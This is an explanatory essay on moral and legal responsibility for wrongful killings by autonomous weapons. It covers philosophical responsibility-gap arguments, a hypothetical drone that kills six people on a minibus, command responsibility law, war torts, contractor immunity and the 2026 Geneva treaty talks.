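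### Control over the risk

Himmelreich's *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) rejects premise 3. He proposes that a commander controls an outcome if it would reliably happen when the commander gave a certain order and would not happen otherwise. Suppose a commander sends a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The commander controls whether there is any risk of a bombing, but not whether the drone bombs one particular truck, because in slightly different circumstances it would have bombed another truck or none.

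To show that this kind of control is enough, Himmelreich describes a killer with two captives and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer can't control which captive dies, and nobody would accept that as an excuse.

Himmelreich adds a second example because a commander usually has better intentions than a killer. The leader of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the attempt is dangerous, and the climber and a ranger die. Himmelreich calls the leader answerable, meaning that the leader has to explain the decision and perhaps apologize, even if it was the right one. The leader would also be blameworthy only if they had been reckless or negligent.

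This is a strong reply, but Himmelreich holds the commander responsible for taking a risk, not strictly for the particular deaths that followed. A grieving family may find that distinction hard to accept. Other theories, which he mentions but doesn't adopt, avoid this problem by tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is responsible for the crash because of the decision to drink and drive.

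### Many people or nobody

Sparrow considers the candidates for responsibility one at a time. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that we should look at the whole chain of command, which already divides decisions and responsibility among people at different levels. If a designer cuts the test program short, an official approves the result and a commander extends the area of use, each has made a wrongful death more likely, although none controlled it alone. Kiener (2025) goes further, arguing that too many people are responsible for harm caused by AI for us to speak of a responsibility gap.

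Several people can each be fully to blame for the same failure, because blame isn't a fixed quantity that they have to divide. If three inspectors each knowingly approve an unsafe bridge, all three are fully to blame. This answers the worry that blame spread over a large team becomes too thin to matter. A harder problem is that blame requires someone to have done something wrong. If ten people each took reasonable care, their actions together don't amount to carelessness.

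Finding someone responsible also doesn't settle whether an army should use the weapon. In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman treats autonomous weapons as sophisticated tools and thinks shared responsibility and command responsibility are enough to deal with wrongful killings. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, Miller (2025) also relies on collective responsibility, but would still prohibit weapons that leave humans out of the loop.

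Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that such gaps exist. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarizes his argument as follows. If we can trace the harm to a responsible human, there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine isn't a fit target for blame, then nobody deserves blame and it is a mistake to demand that someone take it.

This argument works against anyone who insists that someone must be to blame for each death. It doesn't refute Sparrow, who could agree that nobody deserves blame and say that this is why the weapon is unacceptable. Their disagreement is then about premise 1.

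Tigard also treats responsibility as a flexible practice, in which people demand explanations and expect one another to do better. *Find the Gap* (2024) agrees that people hold one another responsible all the time despite incomplete knowledge and control, but criticizes Tigard for not explaining what justifies doing so. It suggests that the practice helps people become more responsible. On that view, one reason to blame an official who skipped a test is that the next official may then insist on testing.

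### The retribution gap

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher argues that when someone is harmed, people naturally look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment. As robots do more work, they will cause more of the harm. The robots won't deserve punishment, because they lack the necessary moral capacities. Their makers often won't either, since in his view punishment requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, not just ordinary carelessness. The result is a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it.

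Danaher writes mainly about civilian robots, and he doesn't argue against their use. Compensating victims is a smaller problem for him, since insurance or strict liability can cover it. The desire for punishment is harder to satisfy, and it could lead people to punish a scapegoat or to lose faith in courts that punish no one. He also sees an opportunity for people who want the law to focus less on retribution and more on preventing harm.

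A company could even take advantage of the gap by making its robots look human so that customers blame the robot. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* found that people are willing to blame machines. The robot would then serve as the company's moral crumple zone, taking the blame instead of a person.

One possible remedy is to announce in advance that the senior managers of a robot company will answer for whatever its robots do, much as commanders answer for their troops. Danaher thinks this might work, but warns that too strict a rule could lead to unfair punishment and delay useful products such as safer cars. The approach would also be hard to apply to software built by a loose network of programmers with no one in charge.

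### Choosing not to find out

Matthias and Danaher mostly have in mind makers who did what they reasonably could and were still surprised by how their system behaved. Premature deployment is different because the people involved could have learned more before releasing the system. They know that nobody has checked how it might fail, even though they may not know how it will.

Suppose a landlord rents out an apartment with a gas heater that nobody has inspected for ten years, and a leaking valve kills the tenant. The landlord is to blame for skipping inspections, even though the landlord couldn't have predicted that this valve would leak that night, because inspections exist to guard against failures that people can't predict individually. Similarly, we can blame an official who knowingly fields an untested weapon, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular failure. If the official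 knew the danger was serious and had no good reason to accept it, fielding the weapon was reckless, which meets Danaher's standard for punishment.

Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that commanders can't ethically use a system, however sophisticated, in a place where they can't reliably understand how it behaves. In Filler's view, people who authorize its use anyway are culpable because they disregarded their duty to minimize harm.

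Someone who is to blame for skipping a test is not necessarily to blame for a death that follows. Suppose a landlord skips an inspection, and a valve fails and kills a tenant. If the valve had a hidden crack that no inspection would have found, the landlord still wrongly risked the tenant's life, but an inspection would not have saved the tenant. An investigator therefore has to ask whether a reasonable test would have revealed the fault.

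Luck also makes blame harder to assign. Two officials might field equally untested weapons, only one of which kills civilians. If we judge people only by what they controlled, the officials are equally to blame. Some philosophers accept that results beyond a person's control can also affect how much blame the person deserves. On either view, the lucky official did something wrong, although probably no one will ever investigate it.

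### A duty to test before war

Most writing on the ethics of war concerns when a state may fight and what it may do while fighting. Regan and Davidovic (2023), in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, argue that a state also has duties while preparing for war. It must rigorously test a weapon that uses AI before deploying it, and develop such weapons in a way that doesn't frighten other states into deploying their own without enough testing.

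Regan and Davidovic want testers to compare a weapon with the alternatives, including a human doing the same job, and to make sure its failures do as little damage as possible. They don't demand proof that it will never fail. They say the army should then introduce the weapon gradually, starting with the functions it has tested best. Testing should continue for as long as the weapon is in service, and parts of it should start again when the army moves the weapon to a new environment. Regan and Davidovic point out in *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War* that it can be hard to say what counts as new. A second desert may be similar enough to the first, but perhaps not if it has different vehicles on its roads.

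The strongest objection is necessity. A state about to be overrun has a duty to protect its people, and an untested weapon may be the only one it has left. If the enemy changes its equipment every few weeks, insisting on complete tests could mean never having a usable weapon.

Necessity can excuse some risks, but not always for everyone involved. A commander under attack may be right to use an untested weapon, but the emergency doesn't excuse officials who had ten years of peace to test it. The attack on Pearl Harbor, for example, doesn't explain why the US Navy ran no live tests of its magnetic torpedo exploder between 1926 and the war. Necessity also excuses only the risks that the emergency requires, so a commander who needs the weapon against ships at sea isn't excused for sending it over a town.

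A state that deploys autonomous weapons too early has a weaker excuse if its enemy is deploying them quickly than if its enemy is attacking. Civilians living between the two armies don't lose their protection because the other side fields reckless weapons. The enemy's speed still matters, because it affects how many people will die if the army waits. But a state can be partly responsible for that speed. Regan and Davidovic note that rivals can't see how much AI a weapon contains, so they may assume the worst, especially if a government boasts of a decisive advantage. Regan and Davidovic suggest that states publicly commit to testing and share some of their methods, though they admit that this could help an enemy build better weapons.

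### A target recognizer in the wrong place

An invented case shows how these views apply. An army has a drone that identifies military vehicles and fires at them without human approval. Testers showed its target recognizer 5,000 military and 5,000 civilian vehicles in a desert. It misidentified five of each, so the army describes it as 99.9% accurate. Only one in 1,000 of the vehicles it marked as military was civilian.

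A commander then sends the drone over a city, where it scans 1,000 civilian vehicles and five military ones in an hour. If it were still 99.9% accurate, it would mark about one civilian vehicle along with the five military ones, so one in six of its targets would be civilian. But shadows and crowded streets reduce its accuracy to 98%, so it marks about 20 civilian vehicles, and four out of five of its targets are civilian. It fires at a minibus and kills six people.

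Anyone who knew the desert results and the city's traffic could have worked out the one-in-six figure without another test. Discovering the fall in accuracy to 98% would have required only a short test. If the army had flown the drone without missiles over 500 civilian vehicles in a similar city, the drone would have made about ten mistakes. At 99.9% accuracy, it would probably have made none.

Who is to blame depends on what each person knew about the desert-only testing. The last row of the table describes a different case, in which the army also tests the recognizer thoroughly in cities. The recognizer does well enough there, but it fails because of something that no reasonable test would have included.

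| Case | Designer | Approving official | Commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed limit | Knew, but reported only "99.9% accurate" | Didn't know and didn't ask | Didn't know |
| Overlooked limit | Knew and put it in the report | Missed that line and cleared the drone for cities | Didn't know |
| Ignored limit | Knew and put it in the report | Knew and cleared the drone anyway | Knew and used it anyway |
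| Tested in cities | Tested it properly | Checked the tests | Kept within the tested uses |

If the designer concealed the limit, the designer deserves most of the blame. Even Sparrow excuses only programmers who were not negligent, and Matthias allows in a footnote that someone can be blamed for selling a machine without a proper warning. The official deserves some blame too, because an official should obviously ask where a drone is accurate. The commander had reason to trust the clearance, but in Himmelreich's view must still answer for the decision to use the drone.

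If the official overlooked the limit, the official is mainly to blame. But missing one line in a long report may be ordinary carelessness, which Danaher thinks doesn't deserve punishment. The family could therefore face a retribution gap even though they know whose mistake it was. If the official and the commander both ignored the limit, each is fully to blame regardless of what the other did, unless there was a real emergency.

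The philosophers disagree most about the drone that the army tested properly. Matthias would probably see a responsibility gap. Tigard would say there is no gap, because nobody did anything wrong. Schulzke could still divide responsibility along the chain of command, but nobody in it would be at fault. For Sparrow, this drone is closer to artillery than to a machine with its own goals, so the commander remains responsible for the decision to use it. Himmelreich would also expect the commander to explain that decision to the families of the six people on the minibus, and perhaps to apologize, but would not consider the commander blameworthy.

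## Command responsibility in law

Lawyers use the doctrine of command responsibility to hold commanders liable for letting their troops commit crimes. Commanders seldom give plainly criminal orders, and a prosecutor must prove every element of an offense, not just that the commander deserves blame. The doctrine took its modern form in the trials after the Second World War.

### General Yamashita

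General Tomoyuki Yamashita took command of Japan's army in the Philippines in October 1944. Over the following months, Japanese forces murdered tens of thousands of civilians, many of them in Manila. An American military commission tried Yamashita there in late 1945. The prosecutors charged him with failing to control his troops, not with ordering the murders. His lawyers argued that American attacks had cut his communications, and that many of the killers in Manila were naval troops who had stayed in the city against his plans.

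A US military commission convicted the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita in December 1945. The US Supreme Court let the conviction stand by six votes to two, holding that commanders must take the measures within their power to control their troops. The Army hanged him in February 1946.

Lawyers still disagree about whether the commission found that Yamashita knew of the crimes. Justice Frank Murphy, who dissented, objected that the charge did not allege that he knew. Murphy also thought it unjust to condemn a general for disorganization that American forces had worked hard to cause. A commander who loses contact with a drone because the enemy is jamming its radio could make a similar complaint, although that commander chose to launch the drone and may have known jamming was likely.

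### Two treaties

Later law is more specific about what a commander must have known. The first treaty to set out the doctrine was the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, according to *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023). Article 87 requires commanders to prevent and report breaches of the law of war. Under Article 86, superiors can be responsible for a subordinate's breach if they knew of it, or should have known of it from information they had, and did not do everything feasible to stop or punish it.

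Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), turns the doctrine into a rule of criminal liability. For a military commander, it has five main elements:

1. The commander had subordinates.
2. The commander had effective control over them, meaning a real ability to prevent or punish their crimes.
3. The subordinates committed a crime, or were about to.
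4. The commander knew this, or should have known it in the circumstances.
5. The commander failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crime, or to report it to the authorities.

The crime must also result from the commander's failure to exercise proper control, though judges have disagreed about how close that connection has to be.

These elements are hard to prove even when the subordinates are human. In 2016 the ICC convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, of crimes his troops committed in the Central African Republic. Its appeals judges acquitted him two years later, partly because the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulties of commanding troops in a foreign country from a distance. The United States has ratified neither treaty, although it accepts command responsibility and can try its own officers under military law.

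### The drone and the minibus

In the hypothetical case of the desert-tested drone that killed six people on a minibus in a city, a prosecutor would first have to identify a crime. Under the Rome Statute, attacking civilians is a war crime only if it is intentional. If the drone mistook the minibus for a military truck, there is probably no such crime, as with a soldier who honestly made the same mistake. Command responsibility therefore does not cover most accidents, even if a drone can be a subordinate.

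Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) argues that a machine cannot form criminal intent, so even if it attacked people it had correctly identified as surrendering, it would not have committed a crime for which its commander could be held responsible.

Whether a commander has effective control of an autonomous weapon depends on the weapon's design. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) argues that a commander can have effective control if the weapon's targets, area and running time are restricted, or if the commander can watch it and call it off. A commander may not have effective control of a weapon that acts too fast to follow or works where no signal reaches it. This could reward recklessness, because a commander who launched a drone that nobody could recall might plead lack of control. A prosecutor's best answer is that the commander had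 complete control until the launch. ICC judges have required effective control at least when the crime was about to happen, so this answer is stronger for a 20-minute flight than for a weapon that waits a month for a target.

### What the commander should have known

The commander's knowledge matters most in cases of premature deployment, but treaties and courts do not all apply the same standard to it. The tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda asked whether commanders had information that put them on notice of crimes. Human Rights Watch relies on that standard when it says that commanders are not liable for carelessly failing to find out about crimes. Under this standard, a commander who never asked for a test has a better defense than one who tested the weapon and ignored the failures, because the first commander received no alarming results.

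At an early stage of the Bemba case, ICC judges read "should have known" in Article 28 as a duty to seek information, whether or not any warning had arrived. The trial judges did not decide the point, so the reading isn't settled, but it would weaken the defense of a commander who had not asked. Buchan and Tsagourias apply this reading to autonomous weapons. They say that commanders must learn what a weapon can and can't do, cannot plead technical ignorance, and must question what the machine reports. In their view, reasonable commanders would not use a weapon in an environment where they "have not tested it".

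That standard still allows for an honest mistake. If the designer hid that all the tests took place in a desert, and the army cleared the drone for use in cities, a court might find it reasonable for the commander to trust the clearance. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) also warns against assuming that anyone who knows a weapon's documented capabilities should have known what it would do. A weapon that acts at machine speed may give no warning before it causes harm.

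Human Rights Watch asks whether a crime by one robot would put commanders on notice about others of the same model. A first wrongful strike usually should, because a fault in one drone is probably present in every drone that runs the same software. By contrast, one soldier's murder of a prisoner is weak evidence about the rest of the battalion.

### Preventing and repressing

Much of what a commander can do to prevent a wrongful strike has to happen before launch. The measures Buchan and Tsagourias list are checks on testing and reliability, limits on where and how long the weapon operates, a list of protected targets, and protection against tampering. They expect the commander to install an available update that helps the weapon tell civilian targets from military ones, and to restrict automatic updates that might make it worse, but not to inspect every line of code.

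Human Rights Watch concludes that the second half of a commander's usual duty to prevent or punish makes no sense for machines, because a machine cannot be punished. Buchan and Tsagourias reply that Article 28 uses the word "repress", which the ICC has defined broadly enough to include holding something back. A commander could therefore comply by having the fault repaired or withdrawing the weapon.

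One proposal would extend command responsibility to an officer who takes over a unit after its weapon has already attacked civilians. International courts have refused to hold new commanders liable for crimes committed before they arrived. But officers change posts every few years, and a software fault can outlast several of them. If a new commander learns of the fault and keeps using the weapon, any later crime happens under that commander, so the existing rule would not protect them.

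### Is a weapon a subordinate?

All of this assumes that a weapon can be a subordinate. Buchan and Tsagourias, who write about cyber weapons, think it can, because it acts within a system of command. Its commander gives it orders, monitors it and can replace it or withdraw it from the field.

Spadaro answers that commanders make the same decisions about every weapon, including howitzers, which are not considered subordinates. The signs of effective control that the ICC listed in the Bemba case include the power to promote and discipline people, which has no equivalent for a machine. An army trains soldiers on the assumption that they have common sense and basic morality, and it can threaten them with punishment. Spadaro considers control over a tool different in kind from control over a person, and concludes that the current doctrine does not cover a commander's relationship to a weapon.

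They also disagree about how a machine's lack of criminal intent affects the commander's liability. Buchan and Tsagourias point out that if a mentally impaired soldier kills civilians, the soldier may be excused, but a commander who could have prevented it is still liable. They infer that a commander can be liable for a subordinate's wrongful act even if the subordinate is not culpable. Spadaro replies that such excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine can never have a guilty mind.

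The underlying dispute is about what the commander is guilty of. If the offense is the commander's own neglect of duty, as Buchan and Tsagourias argue, the subordinate's state of mind matters less. If the commander shares responsibility for the subordinate's crime, the subordinate must have committed one. According to a leading commentary on the Rome Statute that Spadaro cites, the second view is more common among judges and scholars. The statute also requires judges to interpret definitions of crimes strictly and not to extend them by analogy. Spadaro's account of the existing law is therefore stronger, and the argument for adapting that law is better addressed to the states that could amend the treaty.

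### How large is the gap?

Human Rights Watch infers from these obstacles that commanders would escape liability in most cases, and it recommends banning fully autonomous weapons. Its argument concerns machines without meaningful human control and explicitly excludes weapons whose operators can review and veto each target. It therefore does not show that the commander of a supervised missile battery would escape liability.

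The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argued in 2023 that critics of autonomous weapons overstate the accountability gap. He found that they tend to compare the weapons with ideal soldiers rather than real ones, who are frightened, tired and biased. A gap in criminal liability can also arise when people operate the weapons. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Its crew had mistaken the hospital for a nearby building that the Taliban had seized. The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, because it concluded that nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

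Autonomy affects criminal responsibility only when a human who did the same thing would have been a war criminal. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill civilians in 100 attacks, five of them deliberate. Unless someone was criminally careless, the other 95 would go unpunished whether soldiers or machines carried them out. Using machines would therefore prevent a conviction in at most five of the attacks. That is still a loss of accountability, particularly if those five are the worst of the hundred.

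### Charging the commander directly

A prosecutor can avoid the question of subordinates by treating the drone as a weapon and the commander as the person who used it. Under the Rome Statute, commanders are guilty as perpetrators if they intend to kill civilians or are aware that civilians will be killed in the ordinary course of events. The ICC requires virtual certainty, and Buchan and Tsagourias note that recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk) is not enough.

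The drone's accuracy can determine whether the commander meets this test. Suppose the drone scans 1,000 civilian vehicles over the city and its mistakes are independent. If it is 99.9% accurate, it has a 63% chance of marking at least one civilian vehicle as a target. A commander who accepts that chance may be reckless but isn't virtually certain that the drone will make such a mistake. If the drone is 98% accurate, the chance that it will mark none is about two in a billion. A commander who knows that figure and launches anyway is virtually certain that the drone will attack civilians. The defense could still argue that the commander was aiming only at military vehicles.

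But the commander has to know the figure, and one who deployed the drone without a city test would have only a suspicion. The lack of a test can therefore protect a commander at the ICC who should have asked for one.

Other courts set a lower standard of fault. In 2003, the Yugoslavia tribunal held in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić that recklessness was enough for the crime of willfully attacking civilians. National military law can set an even lower standard. An American officer can be tried for involuntary manslaughter through culpable negligence, or for dereliction of duty, which covers simple neglect. These charges fit the reckless use of an untested weapon better than a war crimes charge does, but the officer's own military has to bring them.

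No commander is publicly known to have stood trial for what an autonomous weapon did. Lawyers on every side of the dispute therefore argue from cases about crimes by human troops, such as Yamashita's and Bemba's. The first case involving an autonomous weapon could change several of their conclusions.

### Superiors of the people involved

Command responsibility applies in the ordinary way when a human subordinate commits a crime with an autonomous weapon. Suppose an operator notices that a drone keeps attacking ambulances but continues to launch it over a hospital district. The operator has committed a crime, and the operator's battalion commander is liable if they learn of it and do nothing. Spadaro would apply the same reasoning to the superiors of developers and programmers.

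However, if the operator honestly believed that the weapon worked, there is again no crime for which the superior can be held responsible. Superiors can therefore be held liable on this basis if they tolerate a known fault, but seldom if they never looked for one.

### The officials who approved it

The people most responsible for a premature deployment may never command the weapon in battle. Buchan and Tsagourias exclude manufacturers, developers and the officials who authorize a weapon for military use from command responsibility, because none of them controls it in a particular operation. A programmer who effectively shares control with the commander might bear command responsibility, but only in very exceptional circumstances. Charging the approving official as an accomplice at the ICC would be no easier, since the court's statute generally requires an accomplice to act for the purpose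 of facilitating the crime.

Article 36 of Protocol I deals more directly with approval, requiring a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers can't determine this for an autonomous weapon without test results showing, for example, whether it can distinguish a truck from a minibus. The United States is not bound by Article 36 but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy, and Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of autonomous ones.

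The article has no enforcement mechanism. It does not require states to publish their reviews, and no international body checks them. It also does not say when a software change turns an existing weapon into a "new weapon". An official who skips the review puts the state in breach of the treaty but does not commit an international crime by doing so.

| Route | Who answers | Could it reach the approving official? |
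|---|---|---|
| Command responsibility | The commander | Only if the official also controls the forces that commit the crime |
| War crimes charge for using the weapon | The commander or operator | Rarely, because the official seldom intends or foresees a particular attack |
| National military law | Officers who neglected a duty | Yes, if the official is an officer |
| Article 36 | The state | Not personally |
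| State responsibility or war torts | The state | Not personally |
| Lawsuit against the manufacturer | The company | No |
| Removal from the job | Anyone in the service | Yes, if superiors are willing |

An official who knowingly approves an untested weapon may therefore face little legal risk, even when much of the moral blame is theirs. A national law could change this by making it an offense to certify an autonomous weapon without the required evidence. Prosecutors would then need only the certificate and the test records, much as the prosecutors who charged Cruise needed only its incomplete report.

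### The state and war torts

It is easier to hold a state responsible than a person. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* explains that under Article 4 of the international rules on state responsibility, whatever a state organ does counts as the state's own conduct. An army is a state organ, so its strikes are the state's conduct whether a soldier or a program chose the target. For the same reason, the dispute over AI's role in the Minab school strike doesn't affect whether the United States is responsible for it.

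The victim's government must still show that the state broke a rule. It does not have to prove criminal intent, because the law of war also requires feasible precautions before an attack. Sending a drone over a city after testing it only in a desert could violate that duty. Finding a court is harder. The International Court of Justice hears only governments that have accepted its jurisdiction, and victims cannot sue there themselves. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Iran sued the United States there. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal responsibility.

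In 2016, the American law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that autonomous weapons could do things that look like war crimes, such as shooting down an airliner, without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. Crootof called such serious violations "war torts", after the civil wrongs for which people can sue, and proposed holding states responsible for them. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) accepts Crootof's account of the problem and extends it to cyber operations.

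War torts could encourage testing if the payments were large enough. Suppose a city test costs $2 million and would prevent 20 wrongful deaths. A state that must pay $200,000 for each death would save $2 million overall by running the test. If it had to pay $5,000 for each death, which is more than many American condolence payments in Afghanistan, it would save money by skipping the test and paying the families $100,000 in all.

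Human Rights Watch doubts that many governments would accept even a simple no-fault compensation scheme, and adds that compensation is no substitute for condemning a wrongdoer. That is true, but a family that can't get a conviction may still need the money, and compensation doesn't rule out prosecution.

### Why the manufacturer may not pay

In the United States, victims would have little chance of successfully suing the military or the company that built the weapon. Human Rights Watch lists three exceptions that preserve the government's immunity, covering policy choices, combat, and claims that arise abroad. For example, American courts rejected suits by the families of Flight 655's victims against both the government and the maker of the ship's air defense system.

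Contractors have a further defense, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, drowned after a crash off the coast of Virginia. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the water pressure. The court held, five to four, that state law cannot make a contractor liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers known to it but not to the government.

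The last condition gives a company a reason to be honest about testing. The company keeps the defense if it tells the Pentagon that nobody has tried the drone in a city, but could lose it if it reports only "99.9% accurate" and hides where that figure came from. But the rule requires disclosure only of known dangers, so it protects a company that never ran the test.

The defense may also be poorly suited to commercial AI. Human Rights Watch notes that it doesn't cover equipment the military buys off the shelf, or designs that officials rubber-stamp. A general-purpose language model that the Pentagon adopts within 30 days of release may have no government specification. Its developer would then have to rely on the separate immunity for wartime activities, which might not cover an accident during military training.

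### Relieving the captain

Navies can hold commanders responsible even when no crime has been committed. Under US Navy regulations, a captain's responsibility for the ship is absolute, and the Navy often removes a captain after a serious accident without waiting to establish whether the captain was personally at fault.

In the early hours of June 17, 2017, the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald* collided with a container ship off Japan, and seven sailors drowned. Commander Bryce Benson, the captain, was asleep in his cabin. The officer in charge on the bridge had not called him, although Benson's standing orders required it. In August the Navy removed Benson, his second-in-command and the ship's senior enlisted sailor, saying it had lost confidence in them.

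The Navy removed Benson from command two months after the collision, but its criminal case against him ended without a conviction. In January 2018 it announced charges that included negligent homicide. It dropped the homicide charge that June and the remaining charges in April 2019, nearly two years after the collision, and censured him by letter instead. The officer from the bridge pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty.

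The same custom of dismissing commanders would work for autonomous weapons, because it doesn't depend on whether a machine can commit a crime or what its commander knew. A commander who expects to lose the job over a wrongful strike has a strong reason to ask where the weapon was tested. An occasional unjust dismissal is also easier to accept than a wrongful conviction, because the punishment is milder.

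But a captain runs the ship, trains its crew and writes the standing orders. A commander who receives a sealed drone with an official clearance controls much less, and removing that commander may only create another moral crumple zone. Some of the causes of the *Fitzgerald* collision also came from higher in the chain of command. Government auditors found that 37% of the warfare certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired by that June, so the Navy was sending out ships without current evidence that their crews were ready. After a second destroyer, the *John S. McCain*, collided with a tanker in August, the Navy removed the admiral who commanded the fleet. The equivalent for a weapon that reached its units too early would be to remove the official who cleared it.

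### The talks in Geneva

Many governments want new international rules to settle some of these questions. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that the treaty's member states have affirmed that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. This principle leaves open which human is responsible.

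The treaty's review conference in November 2026 was supposed to decide whether to begin negotiating binding rules. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject in October. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair one of the conference's main committees, proposed that negotiators complete a draft protocol by 2028. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 supporters halfway through the meeting, but Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one.

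The conference decides by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority weakened its text through the last night to win over those two countries. By 2 a.m. on November 21, the draft no longer promised a treaty. Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and by 3:30 both were gone. The United States had favored voluntary norms, and Russia had argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

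The 128 member states instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. They will decide only afterward whether it should be binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

Either Russia or the United States can still veto a binding text in 2028. Løvold concludes that governments that want one will have to pursue it elsewhere, as others did for the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions. Those treaties changed the behavior of many armies, but Russia and the United States never joined them. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could require its members to test the weapons and name the officials who approve their use, but two of the largest military powers would still follow their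 own rules.
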